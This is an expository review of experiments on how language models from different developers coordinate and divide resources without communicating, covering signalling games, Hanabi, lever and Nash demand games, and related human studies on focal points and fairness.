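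Grok was therefore predictable but could not coordinate with its own copies. It averaged −0.75 points over 100 games of self-play, and 53% of those games ended at zero or below. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 points in self-play, and 9% of its games ended at zero or below.

The likely reason is that a model playing Alice decides about one animal at a time. Turning on the light to announce a cat seems sensible, and so does turning it on to announce a dog. A player has to think about both cases to notice that the two signals are the same. As Bob, Qwen3-Max-Thinking did have a complete code and guessed cat when the light was on and dog when it was off. Paired with its own Alice, it would have guessed cat every time and been wrong about every dog.

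The two models that played best, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, were small. Both removed the wall as Alice and quit as Bob when the lamp was their only information. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, from the same developer as Qwen3-14B and about seventy times its size, did much worse.

### Changing the words but not the game

The small models' good play depended partly on wording. Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red light and a blue light, and separately translated the game into German. Neither change affects the payoffs, so a player who reasoned only from the payoffs would play all three versions the same way.

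With red and blue lights, the GPT models removed the wall more often. Perhaps "on" had seemed a natural way to say something, while neither colour suggests a cat or a dog. But Qwen3-14B and OLMo removed the wall less often. Qwen3-14B quit more often as Alice, taking 1 point when it could have had 5, and even more often in German. Grok, Ministral and GPT-5 mini still sent signals that carried little or no information.

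### Playing an identical copy

Telling a model that the same language model would play both roles made it play worse. A model that consistently sees the same code as the natural one could use this information to score 10 every time, as Gemini 3 Pro had already done with itself without the instruction.

GPT-5.2 now removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise always turned on the lamp. A pair that plays like this can expect less than 1 point per game, however Bob responds. Qwen3-14B and OLMo now removed the wall for a dog around 50% of the time, down from more than 95%. As Bob, they also guessed more often where they had previously quit.

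The instruction gave the models a reason to trust a shared code but did not specify the code. In a pure matching game, a copy gets the same question and will probably give the same answer, but here Alice and Bob get different questions. A copy playing Bob has to work out what it would have done as Alice, both with a cat and with a dog. If the model always turns on the lamp as Alice, there is no code for its copy to work out.

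### Strategies written as code

Hayler and colleagues also had models write their strategies as short Python programs. Each program covered both roles, so the model had to decide what Alice would signal for each animal and how Bob would read it. This nearly eliminated failures in self-play, where the same program plays both Alice and Bob. The researchers then paired programs written by the same model in separate runs, and programs written by different models. The table gives average scores in Cat and Dog.

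| Model | Same program | Another program by the same model | Programs by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |

When the partner's program comes from another model, the average falls from 9.75 to −0.51, about what Bob would earn by guessing blindly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistent from one run to the next and did worst with other models, much like the invented models that always answered 7 and 5. Claude's programs often contradicted each other. But the figures for separate programs by the same model are based on only three pairs each, so Claude's −7.50 may be partly due to bad luck.

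Many programs tried to avoid an arbitrary choice by putting the options in order, but they used different orders. Some put cat before dog and on before off, which makes "on" mean cat. Others treated the lamp as a binary digit, with off as 0 and on as 1, which makes "off" mean cat. Hayler and colleagues describe the first rule as alphabetical, but "off" comes before "on" in the alphabet, so strict alphabetical order would have agreed with the binary rule. People usually say "on" before "off", and the prompt also listed turning on the lamp before leaving it off. Translation can also change alphabetical order, since *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

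The same clash appeared in a related ten-round game, where Alice uses a square or a circle to tell Bob whether a blue or a red lever is correct. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order in the prompt, which listed the square first, and made the square mean blue. It expected other models to infer the same order from the prompt. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the words alphabetically, because that order did not depend on how a prompt listed them, and made the circle mean blue.

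Programs written by different models can also follow opposite conventions about who goes first. In another game, two agents must swap places through a tunnel with a section too narrow for both, and they lose a point every turn. In Claude Opus 4.5's program, the agent heading right waits, while in GPT-5.2's program that agent goes first. If Claude's program controls the agent heading right and GPT-5.2's controls the other, both wait. If the programs are switched, both agents try to enter at once and the rules block them. Across all five models, programs averaged −11.5 points when paired with a program from the same model and −21.8 when paired with one from another model. Hayler and colleagues compare this coordination failure with a video of two Waymo self-driving cars at a narrow passage, each trying to give way to the other.

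### When labels help

Labels can also help players settle on one of two equally good codes, as they do in a small game related to the card game Hanabi. Two players each hold a card numbered 1 or 2. The first plays A, B or C, and the second sees this move before replying. If both play B, they get 8 points whatever their cards. They can get 10 if the first player uses A and C to signal which card they hold. In a version the researchers made symmetrical, A can stand for 1 and C for 2, or the reverse.

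This game has the same structure as Cat and Dog, with a safe choice and two opposite codes. But programs by different models averaged 9.53 out of 10, because they settled on A for 1 and C for 2. Letters and numbers each have one familiar order, unlike "on" and "off". GPT-5.2 wrote a program that handled uncertainty well by always choosing the safe B as first player, while still being able to interpret A and C as second player if its partner used them.

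Models that chose their moves one at a time did poorly even with the labels. In self-play on the same game, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 7.80 and GPT-5.2 averaged 7.88, slightly less than they would have scored by always playing B. Each scored zero in about a fifth of its games.

Words were more useful in the game Hint-Guess, where the clue can resemble the answer. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows a card from their own hand as a hint. Each card has a number and a letter, so the obvious hint for 1B is another 1B. Hayler and colleagues paired Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast with one another, and the models chose moves one at a time. The pairs won every game in three of the four kinds of puzzle and 92% of games in the hardest.

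Even here, a model could misread a hint by overcomplicating it. In one game Grok held up 1B to indicate 1B, but GPT-5.4 guessed 1A because it had worked out an efficient code in which each hint stood for a different card and 1B did not stand for 1B. Models that wrote programs were especially prone to this mistake and did poorly at Hint-Guess.

Programs from different families did agree when choosing the first option was good enough. On an eleven-by-eleven grid with prizes mostly along the diagonal, they averaged 0.93 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the first row and column. One program by DeepSeek V3.2 chose the middle of the diagonal, on the grounds that people like to meet in the middle.

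### When labels compete with payoffs

The original version of the tiny card game has only one perfect code, and it reverses alphabetical order, with A meaning 2 and C meaning 1. GPT-5.2 found this code, while Claude Opus 4.5 used A for 1 and B for 2, which earns an average of 9 if both players follow it. Programs by different models averaged 6.48, less than the 8 they could have earned by always playing B. Alphabetical order had helped the models before, but here it suggested a second plausible code.

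Earlier research avoided such conflicts by removing the labels. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) explains that previous work assumed players could agree on a learning algorithm but not on names for their moves. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with ten levers. Two strangers score only if they pull the same lever, and nine of the levers are worth 1 point while the tenth is worth 0.9. Without labels, the nine are indistinguishable, so choosing among them earns 1/9 of a point on average, or about 0.11. Both players should therefore pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can tell apart from the rest.

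Language models read a description of the game, so there is always a label to notice. Hayler and colleagues built a lever game in which one lever pays 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another carries a "big red arrow". Each is unique in its own way. Models writing programs made these choices:

| Model | What it chose |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Reliably the higher payoff |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The arrow in all six runs |
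| GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 | Sometimes one and sometimes the other |

The extra 0.01 hardly matters as a payoff. If the lever with the arrow pays 1 and the other pays 1.01, a player should choose the arrow whenever the partner is more than about 50.2% likely to do so. Gemini and Claude each had a defensible rule, but if paired they would have chosen different levers every time.

Claude relied less on labels in a related game with four letters and four numbers. Matching A with 1, B with 2 and so on earned 1 point, while a scrambled code earned 1.01. Claude chose the alphabetical matching in three of six runs, and Gemini again chose the higher-scoring code.

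### Stronger models and longer reasoning

Neither newer models nor longer reasoning reliably improved play in Cat and Dog. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 0.86 at high. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the model more likely to make up a convention that its partner would supposedly share. They report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 differ by little more than would be expected by chance.

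Three newer models did improve with more effort. The table shows how often each one, playing Alice, removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

Only Claude Opus 5 changed dramatically. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always relied on the lamp, even at high effort, whereas the older GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three-quarters of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol is the stronger of the two GPT models, but it would have been the worse partner for a stranger.

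Some reasoning does seem necessary, since Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think both played markedly worse with it switched off. The useful thought in this game is short: the partner has no way of knowing the code. Further reasoning helps if it leads a model to that thought, but hurts if it produces an argument that one code is natural after all.

### Hints with a meaning of their own

Results from full Hanabi look more encouraging. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints about colours and numbers. The maximum score is 25. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) found that when two different language models play together, their score reliably falls between the scores each gets when playing with itself. Mixing models did not cause a collapse like the one seen in Cat and Dog.

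One reason may be that a Hanabi hint has a literal meaning, which makes it useful without any convention, while the lamp in Cat and Dog has no literal meaning. If a partner calls a card green, the card is green, whatever else the partner meant by the hint. Hu and colleagues trained agents to rely only on such literal information, and the agents scored 20.92 in self-play.

The scoring also makes failures look milder. Hayler and colleagues note that the Hanabi study let players keep their points after losing all their lives, whereas earlier research on unknown partners gave them zero. The strongest models in the Hanabi study averaged about 15 points with software to help with deductions, while experienced people score above 20.

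In a smaller Hanabi game with a single life, Hayler and colleagues again saw Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 fail over a convention. GPT-5.2 held an old 1 that was no longer playable and a new red 1 that was playable. Gemini hinted "1", which pointed to both cards, and expected its partner to play the new one. Many human players follow a rule against hinting at useless cards. GPT-5.2 assumed Gemini was following it too, concluded that both cards were safe, and played the older one first. The pair lost their only life, and the game ended with a score of zero.

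## How can two reasonable splits add up to more than there is?

Two players who each ask for what they consider a fair share can together ask for more than the total if they disagree about what is fair. Suppose one player supplied 70 of the 100 tokens to be divided and wants 70 back, while the other thinks partners should share equally and wants 50. Both demands are reasonable, but they add up to 120. Cat and Dog did not have this conflict because its players shared every gain and loss.

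### The Nash demand game

Schelling's puzzle about claiming part of $100 was a Nash demand game. Both players name a share simultaneously. If the demands exceed the total, both get nothing; otherwise each gets what they asked for, and nobody gets any remainder. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes a version in which language models claim shares of 100 tokens.

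Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is a Nash equilibrium. If the demands are 70 and 30, the first player would get nothing by asking for 71, because the total would pass 100, and would get only 69 by asking for 69. The same reasoning applies to the second player, and to other pairs such as 50 and 50 or 99 and 1. In whole tokens, there are 101 such pairs. Both players demanding all 100 is also an equilibrium, even though they get nothing, because neither can gain by changing only their own demand.

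The game of naming the same number from 1 to 100 also had many equilibria, but there the players didn't care which one they reached. Here each player wants the larger share. The two kinds of mistake also have very different costs: asking for one token too few loses one token, and asking for one too many loses everything. On average, a demand of x earns

x × (the probability that the partner demands 100 − x or less).

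### When the equal split stops being obvious

Nearly everyone who answered Schelling's puzzle claimed half. Nothing distinguished the two players, so any rule that treats them alike must assign them equal claims. To leave nothing unclaimed without exceeding the total, each must claim half.

That argument fails once the players differ in what they contributed, what they need, how much they value the goods, or what they can get elsewhere. A rule such as "take out what you put in" can then apply equally to everyone and still give them different amounts.

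*Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes a 1992 experiment in which Judith Mehta and colleagues tested this with playing cards. Two players were each dealt four cards at random from a set of four aces and four twos. The four aces together were worth £10, so the players had to pool their cards, and each then demanded a share of the money without talking to the other. When each player held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, only about half of the players in each position demanded £5. A third of those with one ace demanded £2.50. Of those with three, 12% demanded £7.50 and another 24% demanded £6.

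When each player had two aces, both players in about 90% of random pairs would have demanded £5. When one had three aces and the other had one, only about 29% of pairs would have divided the money exactly, at either £5 each or £7.50 and £2.50. At least 17% would have demanded more than the £10 available, because the player with one ace wanted £5 and the player with three wanted £6 or more. Although the aces were dealt at random rather than earned, an uneven deal made players less likely to settle on an equal split.

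Even an "equal" split can mean two things. In experiments by Alvin Roth and colleagues, which the same review covers, pairs bargained over 100 lottery tickets, and each player could win a different prize. Suppose the first player's prize is $20 and the second's is $5. Equal chances means 50 tickets each, but equal expected winnings means 20 tickets for the first player and 80 for the second, which gives each an expected $4. Players who knew only their own prize usually split the tickets evenly. When both knew both prizes, they often equalised the expected winnings instead. These players could negotiate, so they could find out which kind of equality the other had in mind.

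### Four ways to divide 100 tokens

Sensible principles can lead to very different splits, as an invented case shows. Player 1 contributed 70 tokens and player 2 contributed 30. Player 1 can exchange tokens for $1 each, and player 2 for $2 each. If they fail to agree, player 1 gets $20 from another source and player 2 gets nothing.

| Principle | What it does | Tokens (player 1, player 2) | Money (player 1, player 2) |
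|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Gives both the same number of tokens | 50, 50 | $50, $100 |
| Proportional shares | Follows the contributions | 70, 30 | $70, $60 |
| Largest total | Maximises the sum of the payoffs | 0, 100 | $0, $200 |
| Nash bargaining solution | Maximises the product of the gains from agreeing | 60, 40 | $60, $80 |

The last principle takes a little algebra. If player 1 gets x tokens, player 1 gains x − 20 dollars compared with no agreement, and player 2 gains 2(100 − x). The product is

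2(x − 20)(100 − x).

The expression is zero at x = 20 and x = 100, and it peaks halfway between them, at 60. Player 2's better exchange rate doubles the expression but doesn't move the peak. Without the $20 outside option, the peak would be at 50.

Player 1 would rather have no agreement and take the $20 than accept the split with the largest total. If player 1 must get at least $20, maximizing the total gives 20 tokens to player 1 and 80 to player 2. Splitting the money equally would give about 67 tokens to player 1 and 33 to player 2.

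The players together demand too much whenever player 1's principle gives player 1 more than player 2's principle would. For example, player 1 might believe in proportional shares and demand 70 tokens, while player 2 believes in the Nash bargaining solution and demands 40. Their demands would exceed the 100 tokens available by 10, so both would get nothing.

### Perfect alone, poor together

If we drop the exchange rates and the outside option, the roles differ only in their contributions. Role 1 contributed 70 and role 2 contributed 30. Two invented models play the game. Model A always demands 50, and model B always demands what its role contributed.

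| Role 1 | Role 2 | Demands | Sum of demands | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 50 and 50 | 100 | 100 |
| B | B | 70 and 30 | 100 | 100 |
| A | B | 50 and 30 | 80 | 80 |
| B | A | 70 and 50 | 120 | 0 |

When either model plays a copy of itself, the two claims add up to exactly the number of tokens available. When the two models play each other, they leave 20 tokens unclaimed in one role assignment and get nothing in the other, so their average joint payoff is 40.

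Self-play does not reveal this loss, since each model scores 100 in every game against itself. The loss comes entirely from divergence, not dispersion. Cross-play can also mislead if the tester never swaps the roles. With A always in role 1, the pair would score 80 and always reach a deal.

A tiny disagreement does almost as much damage as a large one. Take any two rules that each divide 100 tokens exactly, and let d be the difference between what they give role 1. In one role assignment, the demands exceed the total by d. In the other, they fall short by d. The average joint payoff is therefore

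½ × 0 + ½ × (100 − d) = 50 − d/2.

In the example, d is 20 and the average is 40. If the rules differed by a single token, the average would still be only 49.5.

The models could do better if each allowed for the possibility that its partner uses the other rule. In role 1, demanding 50 succeeds whichever of the two rules the partner uses, while demanding 70 succeeds only if the partner asks for 30, so 70 is the better demand only if that is more than 5/7 (about 71%) likely. In role 2, demanding 30 is safe, and demanding 50 is better only if the partner is more than 60% likely to ask for 50. Two cautious players would therefore demand 50 and 30 and collect a total of 80 every time, which is twice the cross-play average but less than they would collect if they shared either rule. Caution may explain why so few players with three aces asked for £7.50. Players with one ace were less cautious,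 since nearly half of them still asked for £5.

If A and B play each role equally often, either rule earns each model 50 on average, provided both models use it, so neither developer has a financial reason to prefer one. But if one developer's model usually represents the larger contributor, that developer would want proportional shares to become the standard, and the other would want equal shares.

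### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues argue that separately trained agents may fail to cooperate for this reason in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). Two companies might each train a system to negotiate for them and never discuss what counts as a fair agreement. The paper represents ideas of fairness as welfare functions, which score an outcome using everyone's payoffs. One might add the payoffs, while another counts only the worst-off player's payoff. Normative disagreement arises when agents have trained on welfare functions that recommend different outcomes.

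The paper's smallest example is a choice between two concerts, Bach and Stravinsky. The players earn 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose different concerts. Bach has the larger total, 5 against 4, while Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the payoffs, so it selects tossing a coin that both players can see. The toss gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

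In some disagreements, one side's preference has no impartial justification. Suppose players 1 and 2 could receive either 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, respectively. Player 2 would prefer the second outcome, but no impartial welfare function would choose it.

Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, had similarly found in a theoretical model of human bargainers that two people who both care strongly about fairness may fail to agree if they have different views of what is fair.

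Stastny and colleagues tested the argument on agents that learn from rewards by trial and error, not on language models. In two games with one obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents usually cooperated with partners that had trained separately. In two asymmetric bargaining games, scores fell slightly when separately trained agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. The agents knew each other's payoffs, so a lack of that information can't explain the failures. In one game, agents designed to punish selfish behaviour also punished partners that were following a different impartial idea of fairness.

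There is some evidence that language models from different developers have different ideas of fairness, though it comes mostly from models dividing things between other people. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the fairest way to distribute goods, and sometimes money. Only GPT-4o used the money to reduce inequality. Only Claude chose envy-free allocations (those in which nobody would rather have another person's share) more often than people did. But the principle a model followed also depended on the form of the question. GPT-4o and Claude rarely proposed the most equal allocation themselves, yet consistently picked it from a menu.

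Newer models differ too, even when they come from the same developer. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) reports how often models judged various kinds of allocation to be fair. One kind was proportional, meaning that each person got at least an equal fraction of the whole by their own valuation. Microsoft's Phi-4-14B called all of these allocations fair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash called 82% of them fair, while Google's Gemma-3-27B called 35% of them fair.

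When players have different needs, an equal split can leave both worse off, which tests whether models will abandon it. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), models negotiated over resources for projects with different requirements. Both sides asked for identical amounts in 12.5% of rounds, and almost half of those rounds ended with a worse division than the pair could have reached. Claude Sonnet 4.5 split equally most often, in 15.9% of rounds, and GPT-5 Mini least often, in 10.7%. The models could have asked about each other's needs, unlike players in a tacit game.

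### Matching can fail without a dispute over fairness

Stastny and colleagues say that normative disagreement matters in asymmetric bargaining but does not arise in pure coordination. Taken literally, this is correct, because if every match gives both players the same payoff, every welfare function scores all matches equally and players cannot disagree about which is better.

Pure coordination can still fail, as it did more than half the time in Ihle's experiment. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge this and give a noisy communication channel as an example, but models can also fail to coordinate without any noise when different answers are salient to them.

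If two developers' models kept failing to choose the same option in a matching game, the developers could publish any convention and both would be glad to adopt it. In a bargaining game, a convention can favour one model over the other, so each developer may hold out for the one that favours its own.

The claim about symmetric bargaining needs a similar qualification. In the symmetric version of the concert game, the players earn 3 and 2 at Bach, and 2 and 3 at Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues note that all impartial welfare functions recommend the same solution, which is to toss a fair coin that both players can see. But players who can't communicate may have no such coin. If they randomise separately, in equilibrium each goes to their favourite concert 60% of the time. They meet only 48% of the time and earn an average of 1.2 each, less than the 2 either would get by reliably giving way.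 Money is easier to divide because the players can split it equally without a coin. Stastny and colleagues also note that one of their learning methods would fail in the symmetric concert game too.

### How unequal payoffs weaken a focal point

A ten-cent difference in payoffs can be enough to stop people from coordinating on a good focal point. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) gave players a choice between options labelled X and Y. When a match on either paid both players $5, 76% chose X, according to figures in a review by Isoni and colleagues, so two random players would match 64% of the time. When a match instead paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, with X favouring one player and Y the other, the expected match rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins.

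At that size of difference, the players whom X favoured were less likely to choose it than the players it disadvantaged, so greed was not the cause. When the larger payoff rose to $6 or $10, most players on both sides chose the option that paid them more, and the match rates were 46% and 47%. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger stakes improved coordination on the salient label when payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal.

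A focal point can still help players coordinate despite some inequality in payoffs if the game looks more like dividing things up. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, showed players a board with valuable discs on it and a home base for each player. Both players claimed discs without talking, and both got nothing if they claimed the same one. In some games each disc lay near one player's base, which suggested that players should take the nearer disc. In others the positions didn't suggest who should take which disc. The table shows the share of the available money that pairs could expect to earn in games with two discs.

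| Values of the discs | With the distance cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The cue helped a great deal when the discs had equal values. It still helped when they were worth 6 and 5, but hardly at all when they were worth 10 and 1. With four or eight discs on the board, such cues improved results substantially even when no efficient division was equal.

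Unequal payoffs may make agreement harder because one player ends up with less, or because the players want different outcomes. A later experiment by Isoni, Sugden and Zheng separated these effects by using a game in which the same player earned more at either meeting place, so neither player had a reason to prefer one place over the other. Pairs agreed more often than when their preferences conflicted, even with payoffs as unequal as 17 and 4, but less often than in pure coordination games. Inequality therefore reduces agreement somewhat by itself, but conflicting preferences reduce it more.

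Players can still fail to match when one option would leave neither worse off. The same review describes a choice between payoffs of 7 and 6 and payoffs of 6 and 6. The first option is better for one player and no worse for the other, but only 60% of players in each role chose it. The rest chose equal payoffs, so about 52% of pairs would match. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), Isoni and Sugden found that players favoured by a distance cue sometimes declined the advantage. Such modesty can cause a mismatch in a matching game, whereas in the Nash demand game it only leaves money unclaimed.

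### Players from different countries

People from different countries can also expect different divisions. In *Culture-dependent strategies in coordination games*, Jackson and Xing (2014) ran online games with more than 1,000 people, mostly from India and the United States. Players in each pair chose one of three outcomes and got nothing unless their choices matched. One outcome paid each player 30 cents, for a total of 60. The other two paid a total of 70 cents, with 50 going to one player and 20 to the other.

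Most people chose the equal outcome. Players in India chose an unequal one more often than players in the United States, sometimes even when it left them with only 20 cents. Pairs from the same country coordinated more often and earned more than mixed pairs.

Wrong predictions contributed to the difference. According to *Culture influences strategy in online coordination game* (2014), a news release about the study, Indian players could usually predict when other Indians would choose an unequal outcome, but they wrongly expected Americans to do the same. Americans expected Indians to play like Americans. Someone who studied only Indian pairs would have concluded that Indian players were good at predicting their partners.

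However, mixed pairs do not always do worse. Camera, Gilmore and colleagues (2024), in *Coordination Within and Across Two Cultures*, had Chinese and American participants play a Stag Hunt, in which both players must take a risk on each other to reach the best outcome. Americans took the risk more often with a Chinese partner, while Chinese men took it less often with an American one. Players in a Stag Hunt agree on which outcome is best and only have to trust each other to aim for it, so they don't need to agree on a fair division.

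## What do models demand when they cannot talk?

No published experiment appears to have measured how often models from different families make incompatible demands in a one-shot division game where the players have unequal claims. Several come close. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso had 16 models play the Nash demand game against one another, but the players had equal claims and could see each other's earlier demands. Aharon and colleagues used a one-shot game in which each player had a better claim to some of the goods, but their models played against recorded human moves. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* gave models different needs, but paired different families only when they could exchange messages. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained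 models on a division game without messages, but against copies of themselves.

### Claims on 100 tokens

Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Sixteen of them, mostly cheaper models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Flash, played each other and copies of themselves, with five trials planned for each pairing in each game. The other nine, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only against opponents that followed fixed rules. The paper gives about 54,560 trials for the sixteen, but its counts for individual models add up to 47,969, so roughly one planned trial in eight seems to be missing.

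In the Nash demand game, nothing distinguished the two players, so the obvious split of the 100 tokens was 50 each. Yet Anthropic's models demanded only 32% to 41% on average. When models played one another, average demands ranged from 32% to 51%. OpenAI's newest models demanded more than Anthropic's. How much a model demanded had little to do with how often it cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

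These averages suggest that pairs of models left tokens unclaimed more often than they demanded more than 100 in total. Two models that each demand 41 tokens leave 18 unclaimed, and two that each demand 32 leave 36. Average demands add up to more than 100 only if both models are near the top of the range.

Caution probably explains the low demands better than generosity does. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split and the other can only accept or reject it, so their combined demands can't exceed the total. Anthropic's models kept 50% to 60% for themselves in that game. They asked for nearly 20 percentage points less when their partner was making a demand at the same time.

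### How averages can hide clashes

Suppose two models each demand 60 in the first round, get nothing, and then demand 37 in each of the nine remaining rounds. Each model's average demand is 39.3, well within the reported range, but their demands clashed in the only round they played without any history.

In principle, average demands are a poor guide to how often demands clash. If both players average 41, their demands could add up to 101 in 81% of rounds and to zero in the rest. No sensible player would behave like that, but less extreme mixtures of high and low demands are plausible.

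The paper does not report first-round demands for each pair of models, which would show whether their tacit choices were compatible. Other researchers could work them out from the paper's public dataset, which records every choice by round.

Another of Affonso's games, the commons dilemma, is in effect a division game. Each player can take up to 50 units from a resource of 100, and everyone gets nothing if the total passes 70. With two players, 50 stands out as half the resource and the most either can take, while 35 is half of what they can safely take together. If one takes 50 and the other takes 35, both get nothing. The paper averages this game with nine other cooperation games, so the results don't show how often that happened.

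### Similar coordination scores

Models from all seven developers had similar coordination scores, which might suggest that they share focal points. The score, which is the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice, ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of only 0.06.

But the score measures how often a model matches its partners, not which option it picks, so two models with different focal points could both score well in self-play.

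Players could also learn to match during a game, since most games lasted ten rounds and every prompt included the full history. Two players who choose at random between two options until they match, and then stick with that option, would miss about once on average. They would score 0.90 over ten rounds without having any focal point.

One of the six coordination games tests focal points directly, but Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary pairs of letters, such as J and F or Q and X, and shuffled their order in every round. This removes most of the cues that players need in a focal point game, though it is good practice in a prisoner's dilemma, where a label like "cooperate" could influence the answer.

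The six games also include matching pennies, in which one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. The best strategy is to choose at random, which produces a match half the time. If the six games count equally, a pair that played matching pennies perfectly and matched in every round of the other five would score only 0.92.

The scores of the nine models that faced only fixed opponents are even weaker evidence about focal points. Some of those opponents always chose the same option, and others alternated between the two, so a model could score well by spotting the pattern.

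### Dividing discs by distance

The Bargaining Table is closer to a test of focal points in division, because the players' positions suggest who should get what. Aharon and colleagues adapted it from an experiment by Dor Mizrahi and colleagues. A blue player and an orange player each have a square on a nine-by-nine board, with several discs of different values around them. Each player privately assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the player they chose gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value.

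Claiming less is safe in the Nash demand game but not here, because players who each assign a disc to the other lose as much as if both had claimed it.

With five discs, each player has 2⁵ = 32 possible assignments, so there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations. The players agree on every disc in 32 of these, and each is a Nash equilibrium. The correct formula for the number of combinations with k discs is 2²ᵏ, not the paper's 2ᵏ⁺¹, which would give 64 for five discs.

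One board in the study shows how distance can single out one division. The blue player is at row 6, column 2, and the other player is at row 6, column 9. The table gives distances in steps along rows and columns.

| Disc (row, column) | Value | Steps from blue | Steps from orange | Nearer player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1) | 3 | 3 | 10 | Blue |
| (4, 4) | 3 | 4 | 7 | Blue |
| (1, 7) | 3 | 10 | 7 | Orange |
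| (1, 8) | 1 | 11 | 6 | Orange |
| (9, 8) | 2 | 9 | 4 | Orange |

The discs total 12 points, and six assignments give each player 6. Two players who both want an equal split could still disagree about which discs to take. Only one assignment gives each disc to the nearer player, and it also gives each player 6 points.

A selfish player has a reason to ignore distance, because the penalty is small. Let p be the probability that the partner assigns you a disc worth v. On average, claiming the disc earns you

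pv − 0.2v(1 − p),

and giving it away earns you −0.2pv. Claiming is better for you whenever p is above 1/7, or about 14%. For the two players' combined score, claiming is better only if p is above 50%.

### GPT-oss with human partners

Aharon and colleagues described ten boards to GPT-oss in text and scored its answers against moves that university students had made in the earlier experiment. The model could not see those moves. For comparison, they scored two simple strategies against the same moves, one that gives every disc to the nearer player and one that claims every disc. The table shows total points over the ten boards.

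| Blue player | Orange player | Blue's points | Orange's points | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| GPT-oss | Person | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Person | GPT-oss | 27.7 | 33.6 | 61.3 |
| Nearer player | Person | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Person | Nearer player | 38.5 | 37.3 | 75.7 |
| Claims everything | Person | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |
| Person | Claims everything | −10.6 | 40.2 | 29.6 |
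| Claims everything | Claims everything | −20.8 | −20.8 | −41.6 |

When both players claim everything, each loses 20% of the value of every disc. Each lost 20.8 points, so the discs must have been worth 104 points in total. We can calculate from the other scores that two people agreed on 64% of this value, and GPT-oss and a person agreed on about 70%. A player that assigned each disc to whoever was nearer agreed with people on 74% as blue and 81% as orange.

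The people kept only slightly more than half of the value and left their partner 47% to 49%, judging by what the strategy of claiming everything earned from them. Two people's claims therefore added up to only a little more than the total, yet they disagreed about 36% of the value because they had different discs in mind. Average demands alone would not have shown this disagreement.

A player who claimed everything earned more than GPT-oss or the distance rule did, as expected with such a small penalty. But recorded players can't retaliate, and the strategy is disastrous when both players use it.

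### Model size and model family

Human partners scored much higher with the larger model, but the model's own score barely changed. With no extra instructions, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B both earned about 28.5 points as blue, while their human partners earned 18.8 points with the smaller model and 32.0 with the larger one. The smaller model and a person earned 47.3 points together, less than two people did. The difference between the models is possibly because the larger one is better at working out distances from written coordinates. If so, the smaller one may have been attempting the same division and failing.

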